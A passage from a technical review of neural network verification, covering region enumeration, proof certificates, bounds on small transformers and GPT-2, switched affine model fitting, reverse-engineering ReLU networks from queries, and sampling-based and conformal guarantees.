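Their own tool, Hyperlyve, handles such networks, but it discards a region when the largest ball that fits inside has a radius of at most some tolerance ε. It then neither searches beyond that region nor returns to it. The paper's proof that the algorithm finds every region doesn't account for ε, so it applies only in exact arithmetic with ε equal to zero.

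Suppose a single layer has two units, one that switches at x1 = 0 and another that switches at x1 = δ, where δ is smaller than ε. Their boundaries divide the square into a left part, a thin strip and a right part. A search that starts on the left crosses x1 = 0, discards the strip and stops, because the left part has no other neighbour, so it misses nearly half the square. Hyperlyve samples the domain to find starting points for the first layer, which may prevent this failure here, but inside each of the first layer's regions the published algorithm starts from a single point. Two boundaries this close together are probably rare, but the proof does not exclude them.

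Missing only the strip would barely affect a limit on the output, because a continuous function with moderate slopes changes little across it. But whether a Lyapunov function falls depends on its slope, which may be quite different inside the strip. Checking at the end that the listed regions cover both sides of every facet inside the domain could catch both problems.

### Proofs that a small program can check

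Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verifier's answer of "proved" comes with nothing similar to check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that verifiers are usually too complex to be verified themselves. Instead, the verifier can write out its proof as a certificate, which a much simpler program then checks.

Each leaf of a branch-and-bound tree claims that certain linear inequalities have no common solution. By Farkas' lemma, this is true exactly when some non-negative multiples of the inequalities add up to an impossible statement, such as 0 ≤ −0.5. The certificate consists of the tree and the multipliers for each leaf. For the property that y is at most 2.5 on the square, it could be:

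| Leaf | Inequalities that a counterexample would satisfy | Multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| First unit off | −h2 ≤ −2.5, h2 − x1/2 + x2/2 ≤ 1, x1 ≤ 1, −x2 ≤ 1 | 1, 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| First unit on, second off | −x1 − x2 ≤ −2.5, x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Both units on | −2·x1 ≤ −2.5, x1 ≤ 1 | 1, 2 |

Here h2 is the second unit's output. In every row the variables cancel and leave 0 ≤ −0.5. The checker confirms that the leaves cover every case, no multiplier is negative, the variables cancel and the remaining constant is negative. The second inequality in the top row comes from the triangle relaxation, so the certificate must also justify the bounds on that unit's sum. For example, adding x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 1 proves that the sum is at most 2.

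Gokavarapu describes a checker that does this with exact fractions. The solver that finds the multipliers can still use ordinary rounded arithmetic, because the checker rejects any multipliers that don't work. Gokavarapu also proves that a leaf with d variables needs at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers. The top row has three variables and uses four multipliers.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added certificates of this kind to Marabou, along with a built-in checker. If numerical errors lead Marabou to report a false proof, the check fails at some leaf and Marabou warns the user. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) wrote a separate checker in a language that is also a theorem prover, and used the prover to show that their checker is correct.

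Certificates can be extremely large because the tree may have very many leaves. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduces their size by 37% to 82% on average. Producing them also slows the verifier down because some of its optimisations have to be switched off (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025).

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, make certificates smaller by storing only the tree. Their checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with 20,000 for a leading verifier, and accepts trees from α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. On 400 problems, it confirmed 93.7% of the proofs from one verifier and 99.4% of those from another. On problems that Marabou had solved, its slowest check took 38 seconds, while Marabou's own checker took up to 785 seconds.

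Without multipliers, however, the checker has to solve every leaf again, and it uses the commercial solver Gurobi, whose arithmetic also rounds. Duong and colleagues assume that the solver is right when they argue that the checker is correct. The checker can catch a verifier's faulty bounds or missing cases, but a numerical error in Gurobi could still make it accept a false proof.

Ladner and colleagues call mandatory certificates a long-term goal for the competition. Even a certificate that has been checked exactly proves a result only about the real-number network, but its multipliers can show how much rounding error would leave the proof valid. In the small network, every leaf ends in 0 ≤ −0.5, so the contradiction holds for any rounding error in y below 0.5. Three-digit arithmetic can add an error of at most 0.015.

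## Do large language models have regions that could be enumerated?

Most current language models have no linear regions because they are transformers, and several of a transformer's operations are curved everywhere. Verifiers can still bound the outputs of such networks, and researchers have done this for small transformers and for parts of larger ones. It is harder to state what a proof about a language model should establish.

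### Where a transformer curves

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. In the outline that Ladner and Althoff (2026) give in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, each block has an attention layer, which mixes information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Four kinds of operation in these blocks are not piecewise affine:

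- **Products of activations.** Attention multiplies the matrix of token vectors, X, by three weight matrices to get Q, K and V. It then multiplies Q by the transpose of K to score how relevant each token is to each other token. Both factors depend on the input, so the scores are quadratic.
- **Softmax.** This function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum. Attention then multiplies the weights by V, which is another product.
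- **Smooth activation functions.** GPT-2 uses GELU(t) = t·Φ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Many newer models use SwiGLU, which multiplies a smooth function of one weighted sum by a second weighted sum.
- **Normalisation.** Each block rescales its vectors by dividing them by a measure of their own size, such as the standard deviation of their entries.

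A very small attention layer shows the effect. Suppose each token is a single number, all weights are 1, and the text consists of a token x followed by a token 0. The scores for the first token are x² and 0, and its output is

x · e^(x²) / (e^(x²) + 1)

The function equals 0, 0.73 and 1.96 at x = 0, 1 and 2, so it rises more over the second step than the first and is not affine. It is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, and an analytic function that is affine on one small interval must be affine everywhere. The function is therefore not affine on any interval. Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, so the same argument applies to a whole transformer built from the four operations above.

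### What is left of the regions

Some language models use ReLU in their MLPs, including Meta's OPT models of 2022. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, converted Llama and Falcon models to ReLU by swapping the activation function and training them further. They did this to make the models faster, since a computer can skip the units that output zero. Each MLP in such a model has exact linear regions in the space of its own inputs, but the whole model does not, because attention and normalisation are not piecewise linear.

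One can also approximate the model near an input x0 by the linear formula f(x0) + J·(x − x0), where J is the model's matrix of partial derivatives at x0. Smooth networks have this matrix too. The approximation supports a proof only with a proven bound on its error over the whole input set. Switched models fitted to a language model's internal states need an error bound for the same reason.

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed interpreting a network through its regions instead of its individual units, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. They found that region boundaries in an image classifier were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. For smooth activation functions such as GELU, they suggested a soft version, in which an input belongs to several regions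 to different degrees. Soft regions may help explain what a network does, but they have no exact formula to put into a linear program.

### A number with 4,000 digits

Even one ReLU layer of a language model has far too many regions to list. The OPT model with 6.7 billion parameters has MLPs with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 units. If the units' hyperplanes are in general position, the formula for one layer gives

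C(16384, 0) + C(16384, 1) + … + C(16384, 4096) ≈ 10^4000

regions, and the model has 32 such layers.

A proof only has to cover the regions that intersect the input set, so this number is less decisive than it looks. A text prompt is a single point in one region, and running the model once shows exactly what the model computes there. The set of all prompts up to a given length is also finite, but GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token prompts.

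If a task has few enough states, a program can check every prompt. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method for small decision problems that writes a prompt for each state the model can reach through its actions, runs the model and records the action it outputs. The result is a Markov chain, a list of states with the probability of moving from each to the next, and a standard model checker can compute the exact probability of reaching a bad state. The method needs no knowledge of the model's internals. The language models generally performed worse than controllers trained for the tasks.

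*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does something similar for generated text. Its tool starts from one text, follows only the most likely next tokens at each step, and checks properties of the resulting tree. Following five tokens at each of ten steps gives nearly 10 million texts. The guarantee doesn't cover less likely continuations, which matter if the concern is rare behaviour.

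A guarantee could cover more than one prompt but fewer than all prompts, such as every version of a sentence with any of its words replaced by synonyms. A sentence of twenty words with five choices each has about 95 trillion versions, which would take 3,000 years to check at a thousand per second. Ladner and Althoff instead enclose the embeddings of each word's synonyms in their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them, and combine the hulls into one continuous set. A proof for this set would cover all 95 trillion sentences. However, most points in the set do not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample found there may not be a real input.

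### Proofs for small transformers

The 2026 competition includes two vision transformers, image classifiers with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The smallest version of GPT-2 is more than 1,600 times as large as either. The properties to be verified allow every colour value to change by 1/255, and the designers removed images that were easy to verify or attack. The verifier α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 tasks unsettled. Ladner and colleagues explain that the networks have only two or three layers and use batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation. After training, batch normalisation only scales and shifts its inputs by fixed constants, so this change removes one of the four sources of curvature.

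Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, bring ReLU back as a tool for the verifier. Suppose that attention multiplies two numbers q and k, both between 0 and 1. The product is at most q and also at most k, so it is at most the smaller of the two, which is

q − ReLU(q − k)

An earlier method always used one of these two bounds. If q = 0.9 and k = 0.2, the product is 0.18, but the bound q gives 0.9 while the bound k gives 0.2. Liu and colleagues replace the ReLU with its lower line, α·(q − k), as α-CROWN does for real ReLU units. This gives the bound

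q·k ≤ (1 − α)·q + α·k

which holds for every α between 0 and 1. Their program adjusts all these slopes together until the bounds prove the property or it gives up. The ReLU appears only in the bound, so listing its linear regions would not give the network's exact output.

The tests used ten networks that classify the sentiment of film and business reviews. Eight had between one and six layers, and the other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. Each of the 1,400 tasks was to find how far the vector of a single word could provably move without changing the classification. With one layer, the new method did about as well as the earlier one. With six layers, the distance it could prove was up to about 3.6 times as long, and on TinyBERT up to about 2.7 times. A longer distance is useful only if it reaches the vectors of other words, and these ratios do not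 show whether it does. All ten networks also classify text rather than generate it.

### What researchers have shown about GPT-2

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, study a larger model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They let every coordinate of every token's vector change by a small amount and ask whether an attention head (one of several parallel attention units in a layer) still attends most to the same token, and whether the whole model still predicts the same next token.

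One technique uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the first of three weights is between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, the first two could both be 0.5, but then the third would have to be 0, which is outside its range. Solving a small linear program shows that the first weight exceeds the second by at least 0.2.

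The table gives the share of cases in which their method certified the answer. For comparison, it also gives the share in which a search found no counterexample:

| Question | Allowed change | Certified | No counterexample found | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, attention in the first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 |
| GPT-2, attention in the second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 |
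| GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 2,700 |
| GPT-2, next token against the 20 likeliest | 0.002 | 90% | 90% | 18 |
| GPT-2, next token against the whole vocabulary | 0.002 | 40% | not reported | not reported |

Only the first row consists of proofs. For deeper layers and the whole model, Zhang and colleagues use a linear approximation, estimate its error by sampling, and multiply that estimate by a safety factor, which is 2 for GPT-2's predictions. They also prove an error bound, but on a small four-layer transformer it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate, so few results could probably be certified with it. A search for counterexamples to the certified results found none in 450 trials, which is good evidence but not a guarantee.

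The input sets are also tiny. The allowed changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the change needed to reach the nearest other token. The box around a prompt therefore contains no other prompt, so the result in the last row covers only one text, which the researchers could have checked by running the model.

The first-layer proofs are still useful for understanding the model. Earlier researchers had identified two of GPT-2's attention heads as detecting repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name. They proved that one head's main target stayed the same under changes of up to 0.0005 in every sentence, but could prove this for the other head in only one sentence.

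Ladner and Althoff check language models one layer at a time because, they state, verifiers do not yet scale to a full model. They study sparse autoencoders, small networks attached to a model to translate its internal vectors into a short list of readable features. GPT-2's sparse autoencoder uses ReLU, so it has exact linear regions, and so does the difference between its input and output. They prove bounds on this difference because an inaccurate translation would mislead anyone who relies on it for safety checks.

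Retraining the autoencoder for one layer reduced the proved limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proved to stay among the strongest when synonyms replaced words. The set of internal vectors for each layer was built from sentences run through the model, so another sentence may produce a vector outside that set.

Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT* (2026), by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, which works towards set representations for verifying large GPT models. Memory is another limit, because standard implementations of CROWN keep all the weights and bounding coefficients on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapt methods from large-scale training to spread these over several GPUs. This lets larger networks fit in memory but does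 not tighten the bounds.

### What a proof about language covers

One part of the competition's safeNLP benchmark concerns whether a chatbot recognises when a user asks if it is human, and a second part covers medical questions. The benchmark follows a general method that Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues set out in *NLP verification* (2025). A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a vector, and a small classifier then uses the vector to decide whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. The classifier has 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units and two outputs.

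To build each input set, the designers produce variants of a sentence with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing, then draw the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the variants. The property to verify is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. By the formula for one layer, the classifier could have about 2 × 10^29 regions, but α,β-CROWN settled every task within the 20-second limit because it does not have to list them.

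But the proof covers only the steps after Sentence-BERT has turned the question into a vector. If a user phrases the question in a way the designers did not anticipate, its vector may lie outside every box, and the proof then does not cover it. The proof also does not cover the chatbot's reply once the classifier has recognised the question. Ladner and colleagues suggest using verified classifiers to filter inputs before they reach a larger model. That is a reasonable use, but the guarantee would apply only to the filter, not to the larger model.

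### No formula for "harmless"

For ACAS Xu, inequalities between five scores can describe the forbidden outputs. A language model's output is text, and whether a text does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. A developer could train a second network to recognise harmful text and try to prove that the language model never produces anything the second network would flag, but the second network's mistakes would all carry over to the proof.

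Robustness properties avoid the problem by requiring only that the output stay the same, which may be the wrong requirement for language. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases, and some of those changes may be correct, because a different word can call for a different continuation. A model can also meet the requirement by giving the same dangerous answer to every version of a question.

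*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a form of guarantee that does not depend on analysing the network. It requires a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The proof can be about something the AI produces, such as a plan or a controller, so developers can treat the AI itself as a black box. The guarantee can also be a proved limit on the probability of harm instead of certainty.

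In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) replied that proofs are about symbols, and that a guarantee about the physical world is only as reliable as the model it is based on. Many of the threats that worry people most involve biology or human behaviour, which nobody can model precisely. Even with a good model, someone would have to measure the starting conditions accurately enough for the proof to apply. Dickson also doubted that AI would improve such models in time.

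Nora Ammann, who worked on the original proposal, replied to critics in 2025 that the guarantees were always meant to be relative to a model. Ammann also argued that an AI system with a narrow task needs neither a complete model of the world nor a general definition of harm. This is a fair answer for a system that manages a power grid, but it is much less convincing for a general chatbot, which people can ask about anything.

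Since then, AI has made proofs about software much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. This supports the idea of checking what an AI produces instead of its weights. But software is a favourable case, because the rules a processor follows are already written down. Making proofs easier to produce does little to answer Dickson's objection about biology.

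Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that even for software, the difficulty has moved to specifications and models. In one case they discuss, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude to formalise the code of one of the company's products, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, accept that the bugs were real. They point out that the exercise does not establish that the code is correct, because a proof covers only the chosen model and specification, which Claude wrote in this case.

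## Can a switched affine model be learned from data, and what would a proof about it transfer?

Control engineers often build a switched affine system by fitting it to recorded data. One could likewise run a neural network on many inputs, fit a model with a few modes to the results, and prove the property for that model. The proof carries over to the network only if the model and the network are provably close on every input, and proving that is itself a verification problem.

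### The fitting problem

The data are N pairs (x_k, y_k). For a network, x_k is an input and y_k is the network's output. For a machine, x_k usually lists its last few outputs and commands, and y_k is its next output. The engineer has to find the number of modes, the affine rule of each mode and the flat boundaries between modes.

Paoletti, Juloski and colleagues, in *Identification of hybrid systems*, explain why these tasks are hard to separate. If the engineer knew which points belonged to each mode, ordinary least squares would give the rules. If the engineer knew the rules, most points could go to whichever rule fits them best. At the start both are unknown. For a fixed number of modes, the problem is to minimise

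Σ_k Σ_i χ_ki · (y_k − a_i·x_k − b_i)²

over the rules (a_i, b_i) and the 0-1 variables χ_ki. Setting χ_ki = 1 assigns point k to mode i, and each point must have exactly one mode. The number of modes needs a limit or a penalty, because N modes can fit N points perfectly.

A natural approach is to guess an assignment, fit the rules, move each point to its best rule and repeat. The error never rises, but the procedure can stop at a poor answer. Take six observations of the stable loop from the section on feedback, where the next state is 0.5·x for positive x and −2·x for negative x:

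| State | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

If the initial guess puts −1 and 1 in one mode and the other four states in another, least squares gives the lines −0.75·x + 1.25 and −0.75·x + 3.125. Every point is closer to its own line than to the other, so the procedure stops. The total squared error is about 1.56, although the correct rules would give zero.

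Points near the intersection of two rules cause a different problem. Juloski, Paoletti and Roll, in *Recent techniques for the identification of piecewise affine and hybrid systems*, tested a system with the rule 0.5·x + 0.5 up to x = 0 and −x + 2 beyond it. The two lines meet at x = 1, well inside the second rule's region. They assigned each of 100 noisy points to the closest rule, and three went to the wrong one. No threshold could then separate the two groups, and the error in the estimated switching point rose from 0.0055 to 0.0693.

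### Methods

Ferrari-Trecate and colleagues (2003) assume that neighbouring points probably share a mode. Their method fits a small affine model to each point and its nearest neighbours, then groups the points whose local models and positions are similar. In the six-point example, with one neighbour each, every local fit is exactly −2·x or 0.5·x. The method works less well when the data include irrelevant inputs, because these distort the distances between points.

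Roll, Bemporad and Ljung, in *Identification of piecewise affine systems via mixed-integer programming* (2004), fit functions of the form

a_0·x + b_0 ± max(0, a_1·x + b_1) ± max(0, a_2·x + b_2) ± …

This is a ReLU network with one hidden layer and an added affine term. A 0-1 variable for each unit at each data point records whether the unit is on. The solver searches for the weights with the data points fixed, whereas in verification it searches for an input with the weights fixed. The solver finds the best possible fit, but 150 data points and two units require 300 of these variables, as many as verifying an ACAS Xu network.

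The bounded-error method of Bemporad and colleagues (2005) also chooses the number of modes. The user sets a tolerance δ, and the method looks for the smallest number of rules that fit every point to within δ. Finding the minimum is NP-hard, so the method uses a heuristic. It then reassigns points that fit several rules and discards points that fit none.

Juloski and colleagues tried these methods on a machine that presses electronic components onto circuit boards. Its head moves freely until the component touches the board. The last column gives the share of the variation in the head's position that each model reproduced in simulation:

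| Method | Data points | Modes | Variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering of local fits | 500 | 2 | 74.7% |
| Mixed-integer fitting | 150 | 4 | 81.6% |
| Bounded error, δ = 0.06 | 1,000 | 2 | 81.3% |
| Bounded error, δ = 0.04 | 1,000 | 4 | 93.5% |

The data and model structures differed, so this does not rank the methods.

Bemporad (2021), in *Piecewise linear regression and classification*, returned to alternating between fitting and reassignment. His algorithm, PARC, penalizes assigning a point to one mode when it lies among the points of another, which encourages groups that flat boundaries can separate. PARC always stops after finitely many steps, but possibly at a local minimum, so the initial guess matters. PARC makes this guess by grouping nearby inputs. In the six-point example, this correctly separates the negative states from the positive ones.

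PARC recovered a random piecewise affine function of two inputs quite well from 800 samples in 2.2 seconds. The tests on real data used 500 to 5,000 samples, 2 to 20 inputs and at most 15 modes. Bemporad designed the models to be easy to put into a mixed-integer program. Solving one such program took 8 milliseconds with three modes and 1.4 seconds with 30.

### How hard an exact fit is

*On the complexity of piecewise affine system identification* (Lauer, 2015) proves that finding the best fit is NP-hard even with two modes. The proof starts from the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each number gets its own input, and the data force that input's coefficient to be 1 or −1. Another data point then requires the numbers, with these signs, to add up to zero. A perfect fit therefore exists exactly when an equal split does.

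The proof needs many inputs. For d inputs and n modes, both fixed, Lauer showed that an exact search takes polynomial time in the number of points. A hyperplane can separate N points in roughly N^d ways, and each pair of modes needs one hyperplane, so the search has to try about

N^(d·n·(n − 1)/2)

assignments. The six points above have 31 divisions into two groups, but a single threshold can produce only five of them. With five inputs and ten modes, however, the exponent is 225.

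These methods cannot feasibly fit a separate rule to every region of a realistic network. One ACAS Xu network in the Hyperlyve tests had 39,835 regions. With five inputs, each rule has six coefficients, so the fit would need at least six data points in each region, or 239,010 in total. A model with 30 modes has to merge many regions and can only approximate the network.

### Recovering a network from queries

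Someone who can choose the inputs may be able to recover the network itself. Rolnick and Körding (2019) do this in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, using only the network's outputs. Along any straight line through the input space, the output has kinks where units switch, which a search can locate by repeatedly narrowing an interval.

In the small network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), the output has kinks at x1 = −0.6 and x1 = 0.6 along the line x2 = 0.6, and at −0.2 and 0.2 along x2 = 0.2. Joining the matching points gives the boundaries x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0, whose coefficients are the incoming weights of the two units, up to scale. The scale remains unknown because doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves the function unchanged. The order of units within a layer can't be recovered either, because reordering them also leaves the function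 unchanged.

A later unit's boundary bends where it crosses an earlier unit's boundary. Suppose a second-layer unit receives ReLU(x2) + w·ReLU(x1) − 1. Where x1 is negative, it switches along x2 = 1. Where x1 and x2 are both positive, it switches along x2 = 1 − w·x1. The size of the bend at x1 = 0 gives w. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm first finds the boundaries that never bend, which belong to the first layer, then uses the bends to work through the later layers.

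The proof assumes that neighbouring regions have different formulas and that the boundaries of connected units cross. It excludes a set of networks that random weights would produce with probability zero. Adding a little noise to the outputs can make the method fail. In the experiments, the method recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks. *Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An Optimization-based Algorithm* (2023) lists scale and complex architectures among its limitations.

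Anyone who has the weights can verify the network directly. If the network is available only through queries, recovering it gives much more than a fitted model, but a finite search may still miss a unit. Rolnick and Körding note that random lines are less likely to hit a boundary that encloses a bounded part of the input space. The search could therefore miss a fault inside such a boundary, so a proof about the recovered network transfers to the original only with a bound on the difference between the two.

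### When a proof transfers

Let f be the network, g the model and X the input set. The property is that f(x) ≤ c for every x in X. Suppose that, for every x in X,

- |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε, and
- g(x) ≤ c − m, where the margin m is greater than ε.

Then f(x) ≤ g(x) + ε ≤ c − m + ε < c, so the network satisfies the property. If the property compares two outputs, the margin must exceed 2ε, because the errors in the two outputs can have opposite signs.

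For the small network on the square, the one-mode model g(x) = x1 + 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. Its maximum is 1.5, which leaves a margin of 1 below the limit of 2.5. This proves that y is at most 2.5, provided that the error bound of 0.5 has a proof of its own. The errors in the four triangles are:

| Triangle | f − g | Range |
|---|---|---|
| right | x1 − 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| top | x2 − 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
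| bottom | −x2 − 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| left | −x1 − 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

Checking both ends of each range takes eight linear programs, but four would have proved the original property directly. For a model with several modes, an enumerator must check every overlap between a mode and one of the network's regions. Branch and bound may need fewer steps, but it still has to analyse the whole network.

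The fitting error cannot be used as ε, because even the bounded-error method controls the error only at the data points it keeps. Its models and PARC's can also jump at the boundaries between modes, while a ReLU network is continuous everywhere. If the model jumps by J, then ε is at least J/2, however much data the engineer collects.

Verifiers can sometimes prove such a bound. Ladner and colleagues describe the LinearizeNN benchmark, which pairs a network that steers a taxiing aircraft with a piecewise linear approximation of it. For each piece, the verifier has to prove that the network's output stays within a stated distance of the linear formula. The network has about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs: two for the aircraft's position and heading, and two for variations in the camera image.

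This extra work can pay off if the engineer wants to prove many properties, or to study a feedback loop over many steps with a simpler model. The errors then accumulate. If one step of the real loop can increase the distance between two states by a factor of at most L, the real and modelled states can differ after T steps by as much as

ε·(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T − 1))

With L = 2 and ten steps, this is 1,023·ε. Stability proofs are even harder to transfer because a Lyapunov function decreases by less and less near the resting point, so no fixed positive ε is small enough there.

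### Testing random samples instead

If proving ε is too hard, one can estimate how often the network fails. Suppose the network violates the property on a fraction p of inputs from some distribution. The probability that N independent samples all pass is

(1 − p)^N ≤ e^(−p·N)

The right-hand side is 5% when p·N is about 3, so if no sample fails, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. A limit of 1% takes 300 samples, and a limit of one in a million takes three million. "95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were at or above the limit, the chance of all the samples passing would be at most 5%.

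The calculation does not depend on the number of inputs, units or regions, so it works for networks that no verifier can handle. But it applies only to the distribution that produced the samples. If users or attackers choose different inputs, the failure rate may be much higher. Even if the distribution stays the same, rare failures matter when the network runs often. For example, a controller that issues 20 commands per second issues a million in about 14 hours.

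A property can also be false even when its failure rate is low. For example, the claim that y is at most 1.99 on the square fails on so few inputs that 300 random points would miss them all nearly half the time. The test would then correctly show a failure rate below 1%.

Samples that were not used to fit the model can also test whether it stays within ε of the network. If all N samples pass, every property proved for the model with enough margin holds for the network except on a fraction of inputs below about 3/N. For a single property, testing the network directly gives the same guarantee without a model. A model helps when there are many properties, because one set of samples covers them all.

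### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction uses samples to choose an error bound instead of testing one fixed in advance. For example, it can measure the model's error on 999 new inputs and use the 950th smallest error as the bound. Another input from the same distribution then has an error within this bound with probability at least 950/1,000, or 95%, averaged over the random choice of samples.

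The same idea can enclose a network's outputs. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes a method by Hashemi and colleagues that uses a training set and a separate calibration set to construct a box that should contain most future outputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifiers NNV and n2v now offer conformal methods. NNV's developers say their conformal method works better on large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

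Such a box can leave out the outputs that matter most. For random inputs on the square, y is below about 1.81 95% of the time, but its maximum is 2. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes the general point that a conformal set need not be close to the full set of possible outputs.

Using samples inside a verifier creates the same problem. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) estimates the units' ranges from random inputs and uses these estimates to tighten bound propagation. The bounds hold, with a chosen confidence, for a chosen fraction of the input set, so a counterexample may lie in the rest. SobolBox, another entrant in the 2026 competition, reports a property as proved when the range of outputs it finds by sampling and optimisation looks safe. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence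 but unsound".

Verification can instead give guaranteed bounds on a probability. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use samples only to decide how to divide the input space. Their method then looks for parts that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and adds up the probability of each kind. For example, suppose inputs are uniformly distributed on the square and the property is that y is at most 1.5. All inputs with x1 ≤ 0.5 are safe and all those with x1 > 0.75 are unsafe, so the probability of a safe output is between 75% and 87.5%. Dividing the remaining strip would narrow this range towards the true value, about 86%.

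## What have switched models of language models shown?

Transformers have no exact linear regions, but researchers have fitted switched models to their internal states and worked out how to extract automata from them. A proof about such a model would apply to the transformer only if the difference between the two were bounded for every prompt, and nobody has proved such a bound for a practical language model. One older kind of language model is itself a switched affine system, so no separate model has to be fitted to it.

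### A language model that switches exactly

Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, designed a recurrent network, which reads text one symbol at a time and keeps a running state h. Each symbol x has its own matrix W_x and vector b_x, and reading it changes the state to

new h = W_x·h + b_x

The state update has no ReLU or other nonlinear step. A final affine map turns the state into a score for each possible next symbol, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The symbol just read is the mode, so the affine rule that applies at each step is known from the text.

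Each score therefore splits exactly into a sum of contributions from the earlier symbols. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0. Reading "p" changes it to 0.5·h + 1, and reading "q" changes it to −h + 2. After the text "pqp" the state is 1.5, made up as follows:

| Symbol | Amount it adds | Later steps multiply this by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| first p | 1 | −1, then 0.5 | −0.5 |
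| q | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| second p | 1 | nothing | 1 |

In Foerster and colleagues' network, a symbol's contribution to a prediction depends only on that symbol and the ones after it, whereas in an ordinary recurrent network it would also depend on the ones before. They used this to explain individual predictions. After "annual reve", their network predicts "n", as in "revenue". Without the contributions from "annual", it would predict "r", as in "reverse".

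The network did well by the standards of 2017. On Wikipedia text reduced to 27 characters, it needed 1.58 bits per character, while an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, needed 1.59 with a similar number of parameters. A linear network without switching needed 3.1. On a larger and more varied collection of text, the switched network fell behind, with 1.36 bits against 1.1.

Large vocabularies are a problem because every symbol needs its own matrix. The smallest GPT-2 represents each position with 768 numbers. A switched network with a state of 768 numbers and GPT-2's vocabulary would need about 30 billion parameters for its matrices alone, more than 200 times as many as the smallest GPT-2 has in total.

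The methods for feedback loops would apply to a network with a small vocabulary that generates text by always choosing the symbol with the highest score. The state then determines the next symbol and therefore the next mode. The scores are affine in the state, so the states that give a particular symbol the highest score form a convex polyhedron, and the generator is a piecewise affine system with one region per symbol. Foerster and colleagues did not try to prove anything about such a generator, but they worked out completely how a 35-unit network counts nested brackets. In suitable coordinates, an opening bracket moves a marker one place along a line and a closing bracket moves it back.

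### Four regimes in written reasoning

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, fitted a switched model to ordinary transformers as they reasoned step by step in writing. They recorded the final-layer vector at the end of each sentence. Eight models, from Gemma-2B to Llama-2-70B, answered questions from eight datasets, which gave about 9,800 sequences and 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps.

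Each vector has 2,048 or more entries, so the researchers kept only the 40 directions in which the vectors varied most. These hold about half of the total variation. They then fitted the rule

next h = h + V·(M_i·Vᵀ·h + b_i) + noise

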